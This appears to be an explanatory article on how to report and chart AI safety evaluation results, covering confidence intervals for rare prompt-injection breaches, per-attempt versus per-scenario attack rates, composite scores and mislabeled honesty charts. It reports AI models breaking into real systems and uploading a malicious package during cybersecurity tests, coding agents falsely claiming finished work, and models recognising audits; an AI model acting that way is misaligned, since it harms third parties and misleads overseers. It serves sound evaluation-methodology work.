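Safety results cluster near 0% or 100% partly because developers train their models to avoid the failures that testers measure. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had near-zero failure rates on Anthropic's automated test of hidden instructions in web pages. Anthropic therefore had professional attackers look for new weaknesses in Opus 4.6, and they breached it in 80.41% of the test environments. When Anthropic tried the same attacks on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, the attacks worked in one of 148 environments (0.68%).

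On an axis from 0% to 100%, bars for rates below 1% are barely visible, so large relative differences between them are hard to see. For example, Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of harmless requests, about 12 times the rate of Mythos Preview, which refused 0.06%.

The usual error bar extends equally far in both directions, so near the end of the scale it can include impossible values. Anthropic gives Mythos Preview's rate of appropriate responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm as 94% (± 7%), a range that extends to 101%. The model's refusal rate on harmless questions about disordered eating is 0.01% (± 0.02%), a range that extends below zero.

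### An interval for one breach in 148

The usual 95% interval for a rate *p̂* measured in *n* tests is:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*)

For one breach in 148 environments, the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from −0.6% to 2.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the lower end falls below zero whenever a nonzero failure rate is under 1 ÷ (1 + *n* ÷ 1.96²), where *n* is the number of environments. With 148 environments the threshold is 2.5%, so this happens with one, two or three failures.

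With no failures at all, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the tester were certain of the rate. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, 148 tests will produce no failures about 23% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate. An interval labelled "95%" would therefore contain the true rate at most 77% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of *p̂*. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the middle of the interval and the distance from there to each end, where *z* is 1.96:

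middle = (*p̂* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

distance = (*z* ÷ 2*n*) × √(4*np̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

For one breach in 148:

middle = (0.00676 + 0.01298) ÷ 1.0260 = 0.0192

distance = 0.00662 × 2.795 ÷ 1.0260 = 0.0180

The interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.7%. It extends much further above the observed 0.68% than below it because the true rate cannot be lower than zero.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval came close to 95%. Bootstrapping, the resampling method that METR uses, also did poorly on small tests. It cannot show any uncertainty when there are no failures, because every resample contains only successes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026)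 warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

No formula corrects for an unrepresentative test. Anthropic cautions that attacks developed against Opus 4.6 may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. An attacker who had studied Mythos Preview might succeed more than 3.7% of the time.

### When there are no failures

With additional safeguards, Mythos Preview had no breaches in the 148 environments. Medical researchers often face the same situation when a drug trial produces no cases of a suspected side effect. For samples of more than 30, the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three", which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate at about 3 ÷ *n* when no events occur in *n* observations.

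The rule gives the highest true failure rate at which a result with no failures would still be unsurprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For 148 tests the limit is 2.0%, so a result of "0.00%" is compatible with a true rate of one breach in every 50 environments.

The Wilson interval for the same result has an upper limit of 2.5%. This is higher than the rule-of-three limit because the Wilson method splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two ends of the interval, while the rule of three puts it all at the upper end. Designers can use either method if they name it and use it throughout the figure.

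The upper limit given by the rule of three is not an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' use of the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. An AI test with no failures in 30 trials has an upper limit of 10%, mostly because the test was so small.

A fall from one breach to none is also too small to show that the safeguards helped Mythos Preview. The evidence is much better for the older models. With safeguards, the number of breached environments fell from 119 to 11 for Opus 4.6 and from 82 to 6 for Sonnet 4.6.

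### Standard errors and 95% confidence intervals

A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary if the testers repeated the test with new samples. An error bar that extends one standard error on each side of the result contains the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is about twice as wide when the sample is large and the rate is not close to 0% or 100%.

Suppose model A fails 20 of 400 tests (5%) and model B fails 32 of 400 (8%). Standard-error bars would run from 3.9% to 6.1% for A and from 6.6% to 9.4% for B, with a gap between them. The usual 95% intervals run from 2.9% to 7.1% for A and from 5.3% to 10.7% for B, so they overlap. If the models were equally safe, a difference of at least 3 points would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

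In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo complains that AI developers who draw error bars almost always use standard errors, often without labeling them. METR was the only exception Arawjo had found. Anthropic's table captions for Mythos Preview should explain the "± 7%" beside the 94%, but they do not. It is probably a 95% interval, because a standard error that large would imply a test of only 10 to 14 conversations, and no whole number of good responses out of 10 to 14 rounds to 94%.

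Many readers don't check what kind of error bar a graph shows. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of the biology students given graphs with unlabelled error bars noticed that the labels were missing. The paper cites work by Belia and colleagues in which even published researchers had trouble telling standard errors from confidence intervals.

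Labelling the bar "95% confidence interval" doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a survey by Hoekstra and colleagues in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a professor's reported 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false, but only about 2% of participants rejected them all, and experience made almost no difference. In *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) object that the survey's design may have produced this result, and that agreeing with some of the statements does not prove a misunderstanding. Their objection is fair. The survey also tested formal definitions, which matter less to a chart reader than judging whether two models differ.

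Error bars showing 95% intervals can mislead in the opposite direction from those showing standard errors, because readers tend to assume that overlapping bars mean no real difference. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so bars can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. If a chart is meant to compare two models, it is more direct to plot an interval for the difference between them.

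### Gradient plots

Arawjo's post also summarises experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) on bar charts with error bars. Viewers treated values inside the coloured bar as more likely than values just above it, although the error bar extended equally far in both directions. They also treated values beyond the end of the error bar as impossible. Viewers drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which the colour fades beyond the 95% interval.

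Arawjo proposes a version for AI tests that works with any method of calculating intervals. The designer calculates 99% and 99.9% intervals as well, and makes the colour fainter towards the end of each. For Mythos Preview's one breach in 148, the Wilson method would give this plot:

| Interval | Range | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.12% to 3.7% | Solid |
| 99% | 0.08% to 5.5% | Fades to 20% opacity |
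| 99.9% | 0.05% to 8.0% | Fades to 2% opacity |

Nearly all of the fading would be on the high side, which suits a safety chart because the main concern is that the true failure rate is higher than the estimate. In September, Arawjo added gradient plots to evalstats, a free program for analysing AI tests. The case for them is promising but indirect, since Correll and Gleicher derived their fading from a bell-shaped distribution, which fits rare failures badly. A plain, labelled 95% interval is already much better than an unlabelled bar.

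### Rates per attempt and per target

Mythos Preview's 0.68% is a rate per target. Anthropic allowed ten attempts in each environment and counted the environment as breached if any attempt succeeded. Between one and ten attempts succeeded in the one breached environment, so the rate per attempt was between 0.07% and 0.68%.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

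1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Anthropic also charted Mythos Preview's results on a 19-scenario test by Gray Swan. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the attack success rate as about 0.1% for one attempt and 4.8% for a hundred. The formula for independent attempts predicts 9.5% for a hundred, about twice the reported rate.

A gap in this direction suggests that the successes are concentrated in a few weak spots. Suppose attacks succeed 1.9% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 18. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but the expected success rate after 100 attempts per scenario is only 4.5%, because repeated successes in the same scenario count once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this spread in practice. Making a model's responses more random barely changed the average success rate per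 attempt, except at the highest settings, but it raised the rate over 49 attempts because more prompts now had at least a small chance of working.

For Mythos Preview, however, rounding could explain much of the gap. A true rate of 0.05% would round to 0.1% and predict 4.9%, almost exactly the reported figure. The starting value is also uncertain. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page on the same unofficial site, gives it as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another.

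The results for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much rounding can matter. Its reported rates on a later Gray Swan test were 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen, but the formula predicts 1.5% for fifteen if the one-attempt rate is 0.1%. Anthropic also gives the counts, which add up to 5 successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. With that rate, the formula predicts 1.05%, which is close to the reported 1.0%.

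Mythos Preview's computer-use results are stronger evidence of weak spots. Attacks succeeded 0.43% of the time with one attempt. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 200 attempts would break 58% of scenarios, but they broke only 3 of 14 (21.43%). Even with so few scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval of 8% to 48% excludes 58%. Fixing those three scenarios would probably help more than a small improvement everywhere.

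### How one rate without the other misleads

A developer can make a safeguard look very effective or almost useless by choosing which rate to publish. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios against a strong automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each. A safeguard that checks incoming content for hidden instructions cut the attacker's success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the safeguard. The safeguard would help a user who faces a single attack, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

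Choosing between per-attempt and per-scenario rates can also reverse a ranking. In computer use, attacks succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 looks safer per attempt. But the two successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all five on Opus 5 were in the same one, so Opus 5 looks safer per scenario, with successful attacks in 1 of 14 rather than 2. Anthropic publishes both rates and attributes the per-attempt difference to noise, and the one-scenario difference is no more convincing.

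Comparisons between studies are even riskier, because one may report the result of a single attempt and another the best of hundreds. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival method. The paper allowed its own method 392 responses per request and the rival method one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

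Repetition alone can produce high failure rates. In another study, a version of Meta's Llama 2 complied with 31% of supposedly harmful requests when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests, undisguised and unaltered, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and got at least one compliant response to 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

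Treating Opus 5's 2,800 attempts as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.08% to 0.42%, which is too narrow because all five successes came from one scenario. For a rate per target, the designer can use the number of targets as *n*, but a rate per attempt needs a method that accounts for how the attempts are grouped. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method designed for grouped questions was accurate at every sample size.

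### What to print beside a low rate

Four details let a reader check a low rate and compare it with another:

- **Count:** the number of failures, including zero.
- **Denominator:** the number of targets or attempts, and which of the two it is. As with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, the percentage is easy to misread without it.
- **Attempts:** how many tries the attacker had at each target. If there were several, give the rate per attempt as well.
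- **Kind of interval:** the level and the method, such as "95% Wilson", or "upper 95% limit, rule of three" when there were no failures.

The label for Mythos Preview's browser test could read, "Environments breached: 1 of 148 (0.7%), 10 attempts at each; 95% Wilson interval 0.1% to 3.7%; lower is safer."

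## Combining several behaviours in one score or one figure

A well-labelled rate describes one behaviour, but someone choosing between two models often wants a single answer. A developer can combine several rates into an aggregate score, or draw them all in one figure and leave readers to form an overall impression. Both methods bring together metrics with different polarities, and a mistake about one of them can change which model looks safer.

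### Building an aggregate score

Policy analysts have built well over a hundred aggregate scores for comparing countries, on subjects such as competitiveness and sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a guide to making them. It concedes that the work depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on agreed scientific rules. For AI safety metrics, the work comes down to four steps:

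1. Align the polarity, so that higher is safer on every metric. If a percentage is better when lower, subtract it from 100. If a metric is best at a target value, as the BBQ bias score is at zero, use the distance from the target and reverse that.
2. Put the metrics on a common scale. Percentages already share one. For other metrics, min-max scaling gives the worst model 0 and the best model 1, while a z-score counts how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average.
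3. Give each metric a weight. Equal weights are also a choice, because they treat a needless refusal as being as bad as a successful attack.
4. Combine the weighted scores, usually by taking their mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, penalises a single bad result more heavily. Scores of 100, 100 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 70 and a geometric mean of 46.

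Converting scores to a common scale does not give them the same polarity. Medical researchers face this problem when trials measure the same symptom with different questionnaires. They divide the difference between the treated and untreated groups' mean scores by the standard deviation, which gives a "standardised mean difference" that they can pool across trials. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its training slides (2021) that this calculation does not correct for direction, so researchers may need to multiply a result by −1.

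Suppose one trial measures irritability and finds a difference of −0.5 standard deviations, while another measures calmness and finds +0.5. Both treatments helped equally, but the two numbers average to zero. Multiplying the calmness result by −1 before averaging gives the correct answer of −0.5. The Cochrane handbook chapter *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) says more generally that results may need converting to a consistent format before analysis.

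### What happens when someone forgets to flip a metric

The table gives three results for two invented models, before and after alignment.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | A, aligned | B, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (lower is safer) | 10% | 30% | 90 | 70 |
| Refusal of harmful requests (higher is safer) | 95% | 99% | 95 | 99 |
| Over-refusal (lower is better) | 5% | 20% | 95 | 80 |
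| Mean | 36.7 | 49.7 | 93.3 | 83.0 |

A reader who assumes that a higher raw mean is safer will choose model B, although attacks on it succeed three times as often and it refuses four times as many harmless requests. When all the metrics are scored in the same direction, model A leads by 10.3 points.

Failing to flip one metric can reverse the ranking. The error changes the gap between two models by twice the metric's weight times the difference between their scores on it. For attack success, that is 2 × ⅓ × 20, or 13.3 points, which turns A's lead of 10.3 into a lead of 3.0 for B. Failing to flip only over-refusal changes the gap by 10 points and leaves A ahead by 0.3. That mistake may be harder to catch, since a near-tie looks plausible.

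Calculating the score of an ideal model is a quick check on a combined score. If no attacks succeed and the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, the raw mean of its three metrics is 33.3, while a model that fails completely on all three gets 66.7. When the metrics are aligned so that higher is always better, the ideal model scores 100.

Scaling can reverse a ranking even when every metric has the right polarity. Min-max scaling gives A a total of 0.67 and B a total of 0.33, because A is better on two of the three metrics. Suppose a model C is then added, with an attack success rate of 90%, a 97% refusal rate on harmful requests and 60% over-refusal. C's poor results stretch the scales for attacks and over-refusal, so B's shortfall on them looks smaller. B's total rises to 0.83 while A's stays at 0.67, although neither model has changed. Keeping the original scale of 0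 to 100 avoids this.

### What an average hides

In Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, an average would have made one large improvement look small. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 8*, the test covered ten categories of risk, and the differences between the models in the other nine were within the margin of error. If those nine rates had stayed the same, an equally weighted mean would have risen by 30 ÷ 10, or 3 percentage points. A reader who saw only that rise might take it for a slight improvement in every category.

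The same system card has an example of the opposite. Mythos Preview's overall harmless response rate on single requests was 97.84%, down from 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic traced almost all of the fall to a new category about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. On a set of harder prompts without that category, the two models scored 99.14% and 99.19%. Whether the newer model looked worse therefore depended on whether the test included that category.

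The OECD handbook warns that a composite may hide serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent. In this case Anthropic named the category responsible in the full text, but readers who saw only the total could not have found the failing.

### Mean, worst case and severity weights

A developer who wants a single number that doesn't hide a poor result in one category can report the lowest category score or give the most serious categories more weight. The table applies these methods to the scores for conversations about suicide and self-harm, assuming both models scored 95% in each of the other nine categories.

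| Method | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted mean | 91.9 | 94.9 | +3.0 |
| Mean with triple weight for suicide and self-harm | 87.3 | 94.8 | +7.5 |
| Lowest category | 64 | 94 | +30 |

The lowest score makes the improvement obvious, but it doesn't reflect the other categories. It is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's true rate is 95% in all ten categories and each test has 50 conversations. About two-thirds of the time, at least one category will score 90% or lower by chance. The developer may then spend weeks on a weakness that doesn't exist.

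The category with the lowest score may have the strictest grader. Anthropic warns against comparing its risk categories because their difficulty and grading rules differ. These differences also affect the mean across categories, since 95% in one category may represent a higher standard than 95% in another.

Severity weights best match what a safety reader cares about, but somebody has to choose them. The OECD handbook's methods include asking experts to divide a budget of points among the indicators, polling the public, and deriving weights from statistical patterns in the data. Statistical weights are a poor choice for safety because correlations don't measure how much harm a failure does. Experts and the public can judge harm, but they will disagree, and the handbook lists political dispute over weights among the drawbacks of composites. Setting the penalty for wrong answers in the AA-Omniscience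 index requires the same kind of judgement.

A developer can reduce the dispute by showing how far the weights would have to move to change the result. For the invented models A and B, A's lead is:

20 × (weight of attack success) − 4 × (weight of harmful-request refusal) + 15 × (weight of over-refusal)

If attack success and over-refusal share the remaining weight equally, B ranks above A only when refusal of harmful requests has more than 81% of the total weight. Most people would accept that A is safer overall, but someone concerned only about weapons might not, because A complies with 5% of harmful requests and B with 1%.

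A combined score is most useful as an introduction to the separate results. If a developer publishes the lowest category score and the weights next to the mean, readers have enough information to dispute the ranking.

### How Anthropic makes its audit total

Anthropic's broadest safety score comes from its automated behavioural audit, a much larger version of the simulated conversations it used for Claude Opus 4.1. An investigator model places the tested model in a scenario, plays the user and often makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it out of 10 on several dozen behaviours. Anthropic then averages the scores for each behaviour across all transcripts.

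The "misaligned behavior" score attracts the most attention, and lower is better. Anthropic defines it as a catch-all for both cooperation with human misuse and undesirable actions the model takes on its own initiative. Narrower scores cover behaviours such as fraud, self-preservation and help with biological weapons.

Anthropic's description lists the catch-all as one more behaviour for the judge to rate and gives no formula for calculating it from the narrower scores. It therefore appears to be the judge's overall rating of each transcript, averaged with equal weight per transcript. Nobody has set explicit weights for fraud or weapons. A behaviour has more influence on the average if more scenarios encourage it. Its influence also depends on how severely the judge scores it, such as whether helping with fraud gets a 5 or an 8.

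The audit has also changed between releases. In the table, a "helpful-only" model is a version without the usual safety training, and the session and scenario counts are approximate.

| System card | Sessions per model | Scenarios | Investigators | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 2,300 | 1,150 | Helpful-only Opus 4.6; Mythos Preview | The same two models |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 2,600 | 1,300 | Helpful-only Opus 4.7; Mythos Preview | The same two models |
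| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 4,100 | 2,100 | Helpful-only Mythos 5; Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |

Totals from different cards are not comparable, so readers should compare models within a card, where Anthropic runs the same audit on each. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. The judge rates nearly every transcript on every behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content, which lowers the average for that behaviour.

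Very different models can have the same average score, even when the average is correct. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results, puts the model's misaligned behaviour at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. A model would average 1.4 if it scored 2 in 40% of transcripts and 1 in the rest, or if it scored 10, the worst possible result, in 4.4% of transcripts (about 100 of the 2,300) and 1 in the rest. Readers could tell these cases apart if Anthropic published the share of transcripts scoring above some threshold, such as 5.

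### What a change in the audit total can show

Within one card, a lower total is evidence that a model behaved better on average in those scenarios, according to that judge. The September card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 cooperated slightly more with misuse and more readily accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A company worried about malicious users and one worried about unreliable coding agents could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same card.

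The definition of misaligned behaviour doesn't mention over-refusal, which has its own score, so readers need to look at the over-refusal score alongside the misaligned behaviour score, as they do with the harmless response rate.

The total is a poor guide to rare, severe failures. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

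Adding one such scenario would barely have moved the average. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. If one scenario in 2,100 scored 10 in 80% of sessions and 1 in the rest, it would raise the average by 9 × 0.8 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.003. A severe failure that is likely only in an unusual situation needs to be reported separately, because readers could not detect it from the mean.

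In July, Anthropic had called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". In the recreated incident, Opus 5 still took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. The two statements are compatible only because the first is limited to the audit, a qualifier that a headline writer would probably cut.

A better score doesn't necessarily mean lower risk either. Writing about Opus 4.8, thezvi argues that risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. Anthropic's own assessments also distinguish alignment from risk. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every measure, yet judged the risk from misalignment to be higher than for previous models, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In September it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk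 from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents, even though Mythos 5.1 had a better audit total than Mythos 5. The audit can't settle thezvi's forecast that risk is rising, but the criticism of reading the score as a measure of risk is sound.

Another weakness is that Claude models investigate and judge other Claude models. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, Anthropic found no case where changing the investigator turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This suggests that the investigators don't favour a particular version, but they were all Claude models and may miss the same problems.

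Anthropic published results for Opus 4.8 from Petri, an open-source audit tool. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute produced the results, using judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures, but the test had only 346 scenarios and used no real tools.

The tested model may also recognise the audit. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones, although it had more trouble with sessions that continued real coding work. Anthropic found only modest changes in behaviour when it suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test. The total score could still improve partly because a model recognises tests better, and the total doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from this.

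### Grids that mix polarities

A developer can avoid choosing weights by drawing every metric in its own small panel. Readers then have to work out which direction is better in each panel.

Anthropic's September card handles this fairly well. Four of its main audit figures contain only metrics that are better when lower, and each caption says so. The figure for character traits is harder to read, because it puts warmth and admirable behaviour in the same grid as condescension and "wet blanket", an excessively discouraging or moralising tone. Its caption begins by saying that lower numbers mean "a lower rate or severity", which could lead a hurried reader to think that less warmth is better. Arrows mark the metrics for which one direction is clearly better, but splitting the grid into a row of good traits and a row of bad ones would mean readers didn't have to rely on the arrows alone.

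Anthropic ends many of the vertical axes below the maximum score of 10, which makes small differences visible. Panels in the same row still need to share a range. A metric that needs a closer view can go in a separate figure.

### Heatmaps and direction tables

A heatmap replaces the bars with a grid of coloured cells, usually with a row for each metric and a column for each model. The designer has to decide whether a darker cell means a higher number or a better result. If darker means higher, model B's column in the earlier example is darker than model A's on all three metrics, so B looks better on every metric even though it is the less safe model. If darker means better, A's column is darker for attacks and over-refusal, and B's is darker for harmful requests.

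Colouring by safety is therefore better for a mixed grid, with the original percentages printed in the cells. Every row should use the same colour scale. If each row's scale runs from that row's lowest value to its highest, the 4-point gap on harmful requests gets as much contrast as the 20-point gap on attacks. A metric with a target needs a neutral colour at the target and different colours on either side.

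Anthropic's assessment of the cybersecurity incidents includes a table that rates three models' behaviour by colour, from red for more concerning to green for less. The colours represent judgements rather than measurements, and Anthropic states that the ratings are subjective. All the colours refer to concern, so the polarity is the same in every cell. Each cell also has a short description, so people who can't distinguish red from green can still use the table.

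Medical reviewers can use a simpler chart when results are on incompatible scales. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Boon and Thomson, 2020) describes one that shows only whether each outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same. The table below applies the idea to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's results and the figures in *Section 8*.

| Metric | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Direction |
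|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm | 64% | 94% | Better |
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 99.27% | 97.84% | Worse |
| Over-refusal | 0.71% | 0.06% | Better |
| Refusal of malicious coding requests | 83.31% | 96.72% | Better |
| Accuracy on BBQ questions with enough information | 90.9% | 84.6% | Worse |

The last column labels each change "better" or "worse", so readers don't have to remember which metrics are better when lower. It doesn't show the size of a change, so a reader who counts three "better" against two "worse" is weighting all five equally without noticing. The percentages beside it help prevent this.

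### Why a radar chart's area misleads

A radar chart, or spider diagram, plots each metric's score on its own spoke from a shared centre and joins the points to make a shape. The OECD handbook includes one as a way to show the components of a composite score. Readers may compare the shapes by area, but the area depends on the order of the spokes.

Two neighbouring spokes and the line between their marks form a triangle. With *n* evenly spaced spokes, the angle at the centre is 2π ÷ *n*, so the triangle for scores *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ₊₁ has an area of ½ × *r*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ₊₁ × sin(2π ÷ *n*). Adding the triangles together, with the last spoke next to the first, gives:

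area = ½ × sin(2π ÷ *n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ*r*ᵢ₊₁

Suppose a model scores 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 on four metrics, plotted in that order on a radar chart with evenly spaced spokes. The area of the shape is half the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. That sum is 1.44, so the area is 0.72. If the designer reorders the spokes so that the scores run 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2, the sum is 0.8 and the area is 0.40. The mean is 0.6 both times, but the first shape is 80% larger because the two high scores are next to each other. Ten spokes can be arranged in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images.

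Area also exaggerates differences. Doubling every score from 0.4 to 0.8 makes the shape on a radar chart four times as large. When the metrics have mixed polarities, the chart can both exaggerate a difference and reverse its message. On a radar chart of the raw results for models A and B, B's shape has almost four times the area of A's. Once the metrics all point the same way, A's shape is about 28% larger than B's.

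Readers can avoid these errors by checking each spoke separately, but a dot plot gives them the same information more easily. The plot has a horizontal line for each metric and a dot on it for each model, so the order of the metrics doesn't change how large any difference looks. If every metric runs in the same direction, with "safer" printed at the right-hand end and the original rates beside the dots, readers can see that model A is ahead on attacks and over-refusal and slightly behind on harmful requests.

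## Checking a figure against its data

A figure can have the right polarity, axis and range and still contradict the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such figures when reporting how honest a new model was. Anthropic put the wrong label on two figures, and OpenAI printed a wrong number above one bar and drew other bars at the wrong height.

### The "dishonesty rate" of Claude Mythos Preview

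For one of its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote questions about things that don't exist, such as fictional theories. Testers asked about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a way that assumed it was real ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected X when asked directly but answered the second question as if X were real.

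The caption below the results begins "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest score, 80.0%. But in the text below the figure, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises. The next figure shows results from a similar test, which measures whether pressure can make a model state things it believes to be false, and its caption begins "Honesty rate". The 80.0% is almost certainly an honesty rate too.

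A figure two pages later has the same fault. Anthropic gave the models 500 requests that needed a tool they didn't have, such as a way to run code, and 500 with something missing, such as an attachment the user mentioned but didn't include. An honest model would point out the problem rather than hallucinate a result. The caption begins "Hallucination rate", and Mythos Preview scores 84.8% and 93.8%, but Anthropic writes that it had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings.

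Anthropic's note about Claude Opus 4.6 provides another clue. The testers deliberately picked prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so its hallucination rate should look unusually high. Its score on the missing-tool requests is only 26.0%, which makes sense if the bars count responses *without* hallucinations. The scores come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card. The table converts some of them, assuming that every response counted as either a success or a failure.

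| Test | Model | Score in the figure | Failure rate, if the score counts successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| False premises | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| False premises | Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Missing tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Missing tools | Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 15.2% |

Both captions cause message reversal. On prompts chosen to expose this fault in Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview made up tool results about a fifth as often as Opus 4.6 did. A reader who believed the second caption would conclude that it does so more than three times as often.

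A reader noticed the first error, suspected a labelling mistake, and worried that people and future AI models would draw false conclusions from the figure. Anthropic's revised card of 8 April lists four corrections, none to these figures, and leaves both captions unchanged. A wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, mentions further corrections on 14 April but does not describe them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the captions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* presents the scores as honesty and non-hallucination rates without mentioning the discrepancy. Its description is correct, but readers who check it against the 8 April card will find the opposite label and no explanation.

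### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 in August 2025 contained chart errors. One slide showed the share of responses that were deceptive when coding agents received tasks they could not complete, for example because they had no network access. A response counted as deceptive if the model misrepresented its reasoning or what it had done. The slide listed a deception rate of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for the older model o3, but GPT-5's bar was shorter.

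PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* observes that o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's. This fits OpenAI's corrected chart, which gives GPT-5 a deception rate of 16.5%, since o3's rate of 47.4% is 2.9 times as high. OpenAI's system card reports the same results as 0.17 and 0.47, with the note "lower is better". The original labels gave o3 the lower rate, but drawing lower rates as taller bars because lower is better would not explain so large a gap. Another pair of bars on the same slide, for 9% and 86.7%, was in proportion, with the taller bar for the higher rate.

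The error was therefore in the printed number, not the bars. Viewers who compared the numbers would have thought GPT-5 slightly more deceptive than o3, when its rate was about a third of o3's. The mistake made OpenAI's new model look worse, but Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* wrongly reports that the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was.

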